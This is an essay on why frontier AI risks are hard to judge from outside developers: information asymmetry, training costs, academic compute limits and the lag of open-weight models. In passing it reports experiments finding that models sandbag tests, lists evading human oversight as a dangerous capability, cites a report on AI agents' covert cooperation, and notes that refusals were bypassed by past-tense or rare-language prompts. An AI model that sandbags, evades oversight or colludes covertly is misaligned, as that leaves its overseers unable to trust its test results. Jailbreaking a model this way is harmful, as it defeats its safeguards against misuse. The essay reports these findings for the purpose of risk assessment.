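# Why the risks of advanced AI are hard to judge from outside the companies that build it

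## What must be known to judge the risk, and who is placed to know it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, answer chemistry questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of these abilities could do serious harm if a criminal misused them or if the model acted against its operators' wishes. The few companies that train frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hold most of the direct evidence about what their models can do. Legislators, scientists, journalists and voters must judge the danger without most of it.

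Training makes a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anyone who has the weights can run, study and alter the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but the makers of the most capable models keep the weights private. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from using or sharing a dangerous capability, such as training it to refuse certain requests or monitoring its users. Developers report on their evaluations and safeguards in a system card.

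### The questions behind a risk judgement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit and drew on more than 100 experts, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Estimating either one for a frontier model requires answers to at least five questions, and different parties hold those answers.

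Judging the risk starts with knowing what the model can do, and developers have the best evidence of that. They have the model before its release, can test it with its safeguards off, and can pay for elicitation, which means using better prompts, extra tools and more computing time to get the model's best performance in a test. An outsider who tests the public product may measure the safeguards instead. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that guardrails can obscure the full extent of a model's ability, and that caps on the number of queries can leave a tester with too few results for sound statistics. The developer's own figures can still be too high or too low. Bengio and colleagues point out that many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, use multiple-choice questions that a model can get right by a shortcut, which inflates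 the score. Experiments have also found "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its ability during a test.

A model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, differ from its capabilities. A model may be able to write malicious code but almost never do so unasked. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's guide to the European Union's code for AI developers, lists hacking skill and the ability to evade human oversight among dangerous capabilities, and lawlessness and misalignment with human intent among dangerous propensities. Developers know more than outsiders about propensities because they see the training records and the model in daily use, but much of the evidence does not yet exist anywhere. Behaviour in tests is a poor guide to behaviour outside them. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave language models extra training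 to make them sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

Outsiders can do a good deal to test whether the safeguards hold. The developer knows how the safeguards work, but anyone with an account can attack them, and one success proves that a safeguard can fail. Researchers have got past refusal training by writing a harmful request in the past tense or in a language that was rare in the training data. Confirming that a safeguard is secure is far harder for outsiders. Even a hundred failed attacks prove much less than one success, because nobody can list every attack that someone might try.

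Evidence about who would use the model, and for what, is scattered. A developer has records of what people ask its own service. Police forces, banks and fraud victims have other evidence, and intelligence agencies may know about groups that have not yet acted. Under the EU code, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers search police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases for serious incidents involving their models, which implies that their own records are not enough. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot see what they do with it. Scams, blackmail and fake intimate images made with AI are well documented, but Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe such harms are.

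The last question is how well defended the world is, and the developer has no special advantage in answering it. The same hacking ability does great damage to a hospital with outdated software and little to one that has fixed its flaws, and the hospital is the one that knows whether it has fixed them. Local knowledge also matters. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa, which might run through mobile-money platforms in local languages that a developer's misuse safeguards do not fit. For biological weapons, the crucial evidence may not exist. The panel found that AI is lowering the expertise such weapons require, but that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberately caused pandemic, remain poorly understood.

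A developer's engineers may know far more about a model than anyone else and still be no better than a public-health official at judging how many people it would hurt.

### What a developer holds and outsiders lack

The most detailed inventory of the developers' advantage comes from the courts. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, examined lawsuits and criminal cases in which one side needed evidence about an AI model or another automated system that the other side controlled. They identified seven sources of asymmetry:

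- The model. Access can mean the weights, the internal signals that a model produces as it works, or just the ability to send it queries. Testing the model itself requires at least the last of these, and training a copy is too expensive for almost anyone.
- Data, including the material used in training, the human feedback that shaped the model and the benchmark questions.
- Documentation, which records design decisions and what the organisation knew. Outsiders can rarely infer this from a model's behaviour, and companies guard it closely because it reveals so much.
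- Usage records, or logs, the main source on how a model behaves after release.
- Expertise. An outsider needs it even to know what to ask for.
- Computing power, without which many tests are impossible.
- Infrastructure, meaning the software tools that make large-scale analysis practical. Lacking them slows an outsider down more often than it stops the work altogether.

Cen and colleagues think that expertise, computing power and infrastructure deserve as much attention in debates about openness as the model and its data, which are the usual focus. The *New York Times* case against Microsoft and OpenAI shows why. OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines on which to search its training data for copied articles. The *Times* side had spent more than 150 hours searching when the programs and search results on one of the machines were deleted. The *Times* blamed OpenAI's engineers,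 while OpenAI said that the plaintiffs had mishandled the system. Whoever was at fault, the plaintiffs had access to the data but could not use it reliably.

Documentation can omit choices that affect a program's results. FST and TrueAllele, two programs that analyse DNA for criminal trials, use the same general method. When a court ordered the release of FST's source code, an audit found that the program discarded some weakly informative parts of the DNA evidence. The documentation had not disclosed this choice, which was later found to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Defendants have also asked for TrueAllele's code, but courts declined to order its disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings that Cen and colleagues counted. Cen and colleagues call the general pattern the "privatization of proof". The side that wants access must first show why it needs it, but often it can't find the reasons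 without access.

These cases concern harms that had already happened to particular people, and several of the systems are far simpler than a frontier model. They probably understate how hard it is to judge the risk of a future catastrophe. A plaintiff can ask a judge to compel disclosure, but a researcher who suspects that an unreleased model is dangerous usually has no case to bring. Cen and colleagues argue, however, that one kind of access can often substitute for another. Fuller documentation, computing power and tools for systematic tests can together make up for part of what an outsider loses by not having the weights.

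### Who sees what

Some observers see much more of this material than others. The table ranks them by how much direct evidence about a model they usually have.

| Observer | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Weights, training records, internal test results, usage logs, unreleased models | Rival developers' models, classified intelligence, the state of most outside defences |
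| Government testers and contracted evaluators | The model's outputs, sometimes before release, and the test results that the developer shares | Most training data and logs, and whatever the developer leaves out |
| Paying users | Outputs in large numbers; a business that builds on the model also has logs of its own use | Weights, training data, other customers' use |
| Free users | Outputs of the public product, with tighter limits on use | The same, and enough outputs for systematic testing |
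| People who only read the news | Announcements, reported incidents, other people's summaries | The model's behaviour at first hand |

Access to information about an AI system varies among the developer's staff and among outsiders. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes three typical positions in investigations after something has gone wrong. The model's owner has "white-box" access to the weights and training data. A business that deploys someone else's model has "grey-box" access to logs, instructions and records of the model's actions. A regulator who arrives after the event has only "black-box" access to inputs and outputs. The deploying business can therefore know more about a particular failure than the government does, unless the government arranged its access beforehand.

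Developers mostly decide how much access outsiders get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) found that outside assessors often had no more than black-box access, and needed the developer's permission even for that. Some laws require disclosures, but the United Nations panel observed that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

Under the EU code reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU's AI Office can request a detailed description of a model's architecture, its evaluations and their results, and its safeguards. The public gets only a summary, and only when one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The developer may remove anything from it that would weaken security or expose sensitive commercial information. In the United States, the government sometimes withholds information too. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*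 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI in the summer of 2026 and decided not to publish it. Without the framework, the public cannot check what a model had to do to pass.

People who follow AI only through the news depend on what those with more access release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the safety policies of twelve developers and found that three had committed to publishing their risk assessments on an ongoing basis. Media reports of AI incidents fill some of the gap, but their coverage varies by theme and over time, according to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), which draws on an OECD study of these reports. Coverage can give early warning of a problem but doesn't show how large it is, so a reader who counts headlines could as easily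 overrate the danger as underrate it.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do before most of these gaps close. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early on weak evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but if it waits for firm evidence, it may leave society exposed to serious damage.

Rules written early can become outdated. Some apply only to models above a certain training compute, which seemed a reasonable sign of ability at the time. Developers have since learned to get more out of a model by letting it compute for longer on each answer, and a threshold based on training alone may miss that gain. Waiting is also risky, because major legislation typically takes years while the best models improve from month to month. Some steps are also irreversible. For example, a developer that has released a model's weights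 cannot take back the copies.

The United Nations panel restated the dilemma in July 2026. This is weaker corroboration than an independent source would provide, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the panel, and the panel's passage on developers' control of test data cites that earlier report.

One way to ease the dilemma is to require disclosure or independent testing before deciding on stricter rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues along these lines. It warns that when an industry researches the effects of its own products, those with the data can end up knowing far more than the public, and it holds that comprehensive evidence helps governments judge when and how to act. Such measures are easier to reverse than a ban, but they have drawbacks. The report says an assessment scheme must take into account intellectual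 property, compliance costs across jurisdictions and the security risks of disclosure.

How much disclosure can help depends on why the evidence is missing. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two causes. The first is gaps in scientific understanding. Developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge in a new model, researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and nobody can give a robust numerical assurance that a model will avoid a given harm. Disclosure cannot fill these gaps, because developers do not have the answers either. The second cause is information asymmetry, which means that developers know relevant facts that others lack, such as what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues stress that this asymmetry would remain even if researchers closed the scientific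 gaps.

Biological risk involves both undisclosed information and unanswered questions. Experiments have shown that removing certain material from the training data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. A developer knows whether it removed such material and could disclose this. But nobody can yet say with confidence whether a model with that knowledge would make a pandemic more likely. The two questions can look alike to an outsider because the public record contains no answer to either.

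The two causes also reinforce each other. Independent researchers often lack the computing power, money and infrastructure to study training methods as well as the companies can. Fewer people therefore work on the scientific gaps than otherwise would, which is partly why some of those gaps remain.

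## What it costs to train a frontier model

The cost of training is the most basic reason independent researchers cannot study frontier models as the companies do. As Our World in Data explains, much of the recent progress in AI came from scaling up existing systems with more computing power, larger datasets and bigger models. Anyone who cannot pay for that scale cannot build the models whose risks are in dispute, or run controlled experiments on how training shaped them.

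### The arithmetic

A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per weight to make a prediction. It then does roughly twice as much work again to calculate how each weight should change. That comes to six operations per weight per token:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

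"Parameters" here means the number of weights. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the formula includes only the weights used.

To turn compute into money, one divides it by the speed of the chips and multiplies by the price of chip time. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, write the conversion this way:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

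Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical top speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens is large but well short of the frontier. Training it takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of nearly 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% utilisation it does about 4 × 10^14. The run therefore takes about 4.4 million chip-hours, which costs about $9 million at $2 per chip-hour. A university group with eight H100s would need about 62 years.

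The cost estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilisation and chip price. For two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15 to 35% in the main phase of training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Within those ranges, the same model would cost between $8 million and $35 million. An outsider who knew the exact size of the model and its dataset could still be wrong about the cost by a factor of four.

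Frontier runs are far larger. The largest known one produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 80 times the example above. It also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, or about 3,500 years on eight chips. Epoch AI calculated the cost in two ways, once from rental prices and once from electricity plus the loss in value of purchased chips, and got $490 million both times. The agreement is limited evidence that the figure is right, because both calculations start from the same number of chip-hours, which is based on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls often vague.

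The simple formula describes training on a fixed body of text, so it also misses reinforcement learning, which is a growing part of the work. In this stage, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, so the developer also pays for the computing that generates the attempts. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much computing power on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Chips also run at lower utilisation during reinforcement learning, so each operation costs more.

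### Epoch AI's estimates, and what has happened since

The best-known study of training costs is *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), from Epoch AI and Stanford University. It estimated the cost of 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. It found that the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model, had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1).

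The main method in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) calculates hardware cost as the value that the hardware loses during a training run. Chips lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones appear, so using a chip for a tenth of a year costs roughly 3% of its value at the start of the run. The estimates also include servers, networking equipment and electricity. By this method, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million.

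Other ways of counting produce very different figures for the same models. Estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high on average. The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million to buy, twenty times the figure above. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, puts the cost of training Gemini Ultra at almost $200 million. That is more than six times the $30 million Cottier and colleagues calculated, probably because the higher figure uses rental prices while Google owns its chips.

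The higher figures are the better guide to whether outsiders can repeat a training run. The $40 million figure is what GPT-4 cost a company that would go on using the hardware for other things. A university has no such hardware and no later models to spread the expense over, so it would have to buy the chips or rent them, if it could find a supplier with thousands of linked chips free for months.

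Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Publicly known costs have lagged behind that trend. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, which as of July 2026 had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have made it about eighteen times. Growth in spending on single runs may have slowed, but it is at least as likely that the costliest runs are missing, since the chart can include only models for which Epoch AI has an estimate, and its largest known run dates from July 2025.

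Forecasts from inside the industry have not been reliable. Cottier and colleagues reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a year later, cost about half that. Costs also cannot keep growing steeply forever. Fortune (2024) reported that Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, warned in 2023 that by around the mid-2030s the hardware for training one frontier model could in theory cost more than the US economy produces in a year.

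For 2026, the figures on companies' total spending are better than those on any single training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic has also committed $518 billion to computing power over the next decade, and must pay most of that whether or not it uses the capacity, according to its prospectus, as reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

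These totals cover more than training, because they include the computing that answers customers' questions, which took about half of OpenAI's capacity in 2025. But they show how much a developer could devote to an experiment. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s. In theory, that is enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in six days.

### Why the final run understates the barrier

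Before a final training run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that about $500 million of it went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o.

The $5 billion is an estimate based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion was one year's share of an expense that OpenAI spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years and doubled it. Without the doubling, the total would be $4 billion, and the final runs would still be only about an eighth of it.

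Better evidence became available in January 2026, when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares to the public and had to disclose their spending. Denain and Wu compared the disclosed totals with their own estimates for the models each company had released.

| Company and period of spending | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
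| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The final-run share of spending is least certain for MiniMax, because about 40% of its estimated final-run spending went to one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Still, final runs accounted for less than half of the money spent at all three companies, although they differ greatly in size and work in different countries.

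Cottier and colleagues assumed in 2024 that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. The newer figures instead imply that a company spends 4 to 10 times as much on research as on final runs. The two measures differ somewhat. The newer one includes research that may serve later models. It also counts dollars rather than compute, and experiments get less computation per dollar than final runs because they leave chips idle more often. Even so, $490 million is probably a small part of what an outsider would have to spend to develop a model like Grok 4 independently.

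Cottier and colleagues studied four models in detail, including GPT-4, and estimated that research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of development costs, counting shares in the company as pay. Electricity accounted for only 2 to 6%.

Someone who wants to check a result does not need to repeat all the research that led to it. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could reproduce it for a fraction of the original cost. The same applies to a scientist testing a safety claim, but only if the developer says what it did. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 whose release terms Epoch AI had recorded, developers released 80 without their training code and only four with open-source training code, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Secrecy multiplies the cost of checking, because an outsider who does not know the method must pay for the research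 to find it as well as for the training run.

### Data

A team with enough chips would still need data. The leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens. Some prominent researchers say that developers have already used up the high-quality human text available, a situation known as "peak data". Stanford HAI cites projections by Epoch AI that developers will run out between 2026 and 2032, under certain assumptions. AI-generated text has not solved the problem. Mixing it with human text can make the first stage of training five to ten times faster, but it has not led to a better final model.

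Developers therefore have good reason to look for data that others lack. They can license text from publishers and archives. They can pay people to write good answers and to rate the model's answers, known as "human feedback". For reinforcement learning, they need large sets of tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a test. They can also train on records of how people use their products, where their privacy terms allow it. An outsider could in principle buy the first three kinds of data, but usage records come only from having customers, and OpenAI has around a billion.

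Nobody outside the companies knows what all this costs. For Anthropic's spending in 2025, Epoch AI pieced together a breakdown from press reports: $4.1 billion for research computing, $2.7 billion for serving users, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else combined. Payments for data are presumably somewhere in the last sum. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withhold the size of the training datasets for several of their largest models, along with the number of parameters and the length of training. Those are the inputs to the formula for training compute, so an outsider cannot apply it to the models that matter most. (Researchers also score developers on how much they disclose about data and compute.)

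Epoch AI then has to estimate compute in other ways. It can use the developer's hardware and how long it ran, if it knows both. Otherwise it may use the model's test results. Epoch AI estimates 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, from its benchmark scores, and marks the estimate as low-precision. This is reasonable as a rough guide, but using it to work out how much ability a given amount of compute produces would be circular.

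Good data can partly make up for a lack of chips. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. It has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but does about as well on several benchmarks because its developers carefully selected and cleaned its training data. Those benchmarks do not show whether a small organisation could also come close to a frontier model on the abilities that worry people most, such as carrying out a long attack on a computer network.

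### What universities can afford

Academics who have any AI chips typically have one to eight, according to Stanford HAI's brief of December 2024. A few universities have bought more. Harvard acquired 384 H100s, the University of Texas at Austin 600 and Princeton 300. In the week Princeton announced its purchase, Meta said it would buy 350,000. The table shows how long different owners would need for the two runs discussed above if all their chips were H100s and worked on nothing else. It does not account for losses from coordinating very large numbers of chips.

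| Chips | The $9 million example | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (the top of the typical academic range) | 62 years | 3,500 years |
| 300 (Princeton's purchase) | 20 months | 94 years |
| 100,000 (xAI's cluster in 2024) | 2 days | 100 days |
| 1.7 million (OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025) | 3 hours | 6 days |

Chips are not improving fast enough for outsiders on a fixed budget to catch up with the companies that build frontier models. The rate of improvement that Cottier and colleagues used implies that a fixed budget buys about 38% more computing each year, while Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

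Universities once built most of the largest models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers 650 notable models. Among those in the top quarter by compute for their time, academic labs produced about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams produced 81%. The divide is sharpest for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that others then adapt to many uses. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one. The rest came from collaborations and other organisations.

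More recent counts show the same pattern. Stanford HAI lists 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia, though the list is hand-picked, not a census.

Besiroglu and colleagues also found that, across 25 subfields of machine learning, the academic share of papers fell furthest where mentions of computing power rose most. Many academics instead studied models that companies had already trained and released. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the number of papers on Google's openly released language model BERT rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Besiroglu and colleagues worry that universities will do less to scrutinise influential models as a result.

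Their data do not prove that cost alone drove academics away. They note that university researchers have broader interests and may see little scientific novelty in scaling up a known method. Universities also lack the specialised engineers who keep thousands of chips working together.

One survey, however, suggests that computing is not the main constraint for many AI researchers. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States, about two thirds of them academics. 90% rated specialised knowledge or talent as very or extremely important to their most significant project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of computing. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and only about a fifth would first buy computing. They abandoned projects more often for lack of data or staff than for lack of chips.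 Academics were not significantly more worried than industry researchers about future access to computing, and reported using about as many chip-hours on their largest projects.

The survey is good evidence about AI researchers in general, but weaker evidence about frontier models. Gelles and colleagues ran it in the spring and summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and the spending that followed. They measured use in chip-hours, which count an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one, and they acknowledge that academics may have been using slower chips. Most of the respondents' projects did not need a frontier model. People also tend to choose questions they can answer with the machines they have, so someone who gave up on large-scale training years ago may honestly report no shortage of computing power.

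Two of the survey's results support this reading. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their computing needs had outgrown their access over the previous two years. The researchers who already used the most computing were also the most worried about getting enough, and they are the closest group in the survey to the people who would repeat a frontier experiment.

Still, the survey suggests that chips are not the only obstacle. Gelles and colleagues argue that subsidizing computing without also addressing talent and data could even worsen inequality, since the groups that already have both would benefit most. Cen and colleagues found a similar problem in the courts, where litigants with access to a system often lacked the expertise or tools to examine it.

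Public programmes try to fill part of the gap. The best known is the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), meant to give researchers computing time, data and software. Proposals put its cost at $2.25 billion, and the National Science Foundation opened a far smaller pilot in January 2024. Even the full $2.25 billion would pay for fewer than five runs the size of Grok 4, and it is less than a quarter of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The same money would pay for about 250 runs of the $9 million example, so the programme could support a great deal of research below the frontier. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend giving priority to research that companies are likely to neglect, including safety, security and the inner workings of large models.

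### The experiments that outsiders cannot run

Three kinds of experiment would help most in explaining why a frontier model behaves as it does, but outsiders cannot afford the training they require.

The simplest way to find the cause of a behaviour is to train the model again with one thing changed. Suppose a model gives useful advice on growing dangerous viruses. A researcher could remove the virology papers from the training data, repeat the run and see whether the ability disappears. At the scale of Grok 4, the second run would cost about $490 million. The researcher would also need the original data and code to be sure that nothing else had changed.

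A single comparison may also mislead. Training starts from random numbers and takes the data in a random order, so two runs with the same recipe yield somewhat different models. Researchers have to repeat the run to learn whether the method regularly produces a dangerous tendency or one run produced it by chance. Five runs with the virology papers and five without would cost $4.9 billion, about as much as OpenAI spent on all its research computing in 2024. At $9 million a run, as in the earlier example, the same experiment would cost about $90 million, still more than almost any academic grant.

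Researchers want to know whether abilities emerge gradually or suddenly during training, which matters for safety because a sudden jump would leave less time for warning. To find out, they need copies of the model from many points in the run, and an outsider would have to pay for the entire run to get them. The developer usually has some already, because engineers save copies at intervals in case the hardware fails. Sharing them would take little extra computing, so the main obstacle here is the developer's wish to protect its technology and keep the weights secure.

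Outsiders can do all of this with small models, and in some experiments they can use open-weight models in place of larger ones. But they cannot use a small model to study how an ability develops if the model never acquires that ability.

The companies have their own reason not to run such experiments at full size, since half a billion dollars spent repeating an old run can't go into the next model. The developers themselves may therefore not know some of what outsiders most want to know about frontier training.

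## What smaller and openly released models can tell outsiders

The best objection to the argument from cost is that outsiders may not need to train a frontier model if they can download one that is nearly as good. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai release open-weight models that are only months behind the best closed models, whose weights are private. But the objection succeeds only if what researchers learn from these models is also true of frontier models.

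### How far behind open-weight models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Using this index, Epoch estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 only after about 14 months, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

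Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the leading model by an average of four months, or 8 index points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day in that period, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. That day's lag was the time between the two dates.

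"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. If Epoch AI had required the open model to score higher outright, the lag would have been six months.

Others have used different tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability. Barry also measured it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a version of Epoch AI's index built for that purpose. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company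 Artificial Analysis.

| Date | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index, average | 3 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, average | 4 months |
| 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek's own results for DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI's results for the same model | 8 months |
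| July 2026 | AISI's hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's evaluation, its model performed about as well as closed models released two months earlier, while in CAISI's it matched GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that are not public. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap on GPQA-Diamond is smaller partly because both models are close to the maximum score, which leaves little room for them to differ.

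The comparison of 17 benchmarks in the table shows the same pattern. It sets score thresholds for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model to cross each one and the first open model to do so. On private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, the gap was nearly twice as long as on public ones. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests.

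A more innocent explanation for low scores is a faulty set-up at an outside company hosting the model. Testers often run open models through hosting companies that store no data, to keep their questions secret. A faulty set-up is unlikely to explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud chips itself and reproduced the developer's GPQA-Diamond score as a check.

Other differences depend on the end date used to measure the lag. Raschka found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. Measured to 3 December 2026, 29 days after the weights came out, the lag was 93 days.

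The same effect makes the gap in hacking ability look as if it grew during 2026. AISI compared release dates and put GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model from June, four to seven months behind. Barry put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind, but that estimate counts to October, and Z.ai released the model in August. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on the cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By release date, then, GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind. They warn that some scores on this index come from only a few tests.

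The lag also depends on the ability being tested. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2 about equal to a December 2025 model overall, but about equal to a February 2026 model in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open and closed models perform about equally on a test of agents working in a computer terminal. But when models had to find several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%.

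Long tasks seem to be a particular weakness. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole computer networks, it only got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

These figures compare only released models. They measure the lag from a closed model's public release, which may come well after its developer finished training it. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before release, an open model that appears four months behind is actually seven months behind.

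### What a lag of a few months means

A few months can be a small or a large difference, depending on how fast models improve. If some measure of ability doubles every *d* months, then a lag of *L* months means that the open model is behind by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If the doubling time is four months, a four-month lag gives a factor of 2, and a ten-month lag gives 2^2.5, or about 5.7. The four-month doubling time is only an illustration. With a doubling time of six months, the ten-month lag would give a factor of about 3.2, and with a doubling time of three months, it would give about 10.

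Mozilla compared open and closed models using "time horizons", a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla estimated that the time horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months and that open models were 4.4 months behind, which makes the closed models' time horizon 1.74 times as long. When the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open one can handle tasks of about seven hours. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's. It also found that the time horizon of open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months, so the ratio would shrink if both trends continued.

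Such trends are becoming harder to follow. According to METR's latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

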